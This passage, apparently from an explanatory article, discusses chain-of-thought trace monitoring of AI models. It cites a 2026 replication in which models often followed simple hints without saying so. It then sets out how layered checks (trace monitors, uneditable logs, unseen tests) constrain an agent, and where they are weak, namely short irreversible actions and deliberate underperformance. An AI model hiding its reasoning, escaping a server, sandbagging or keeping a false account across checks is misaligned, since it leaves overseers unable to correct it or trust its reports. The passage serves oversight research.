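The most serious harms may also be the hardest to hide. Schulz, like Korbak and colleagues, thinks a model would probably need written reasoning for something as complex as escaping from a server. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 replication, tested 11 models from several developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without saying so. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than they would have reached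 the same answers with no hint. This suggests that models do not secretly use hints that take work to exploit. It is weaker evidence about whether they would disclose using a complex hint, because they seldom used one.

Readable reasoning also doesn't have to be the only evidence. OpenAI describes trace monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. An agent that has to get past a trace monitor, a log it cannot edit and tests it has not seen must keep its account consistent with all three. That is harder than writing one innocent paragraph, and it gets harder as the task gets longer. Relying on traces is therefore reasonable for long tasks with results that someone can check, even though no single trace proves honest intent. The case for relying on them is much weaker for short actions that cannot be undone and for deliberate underperformance.
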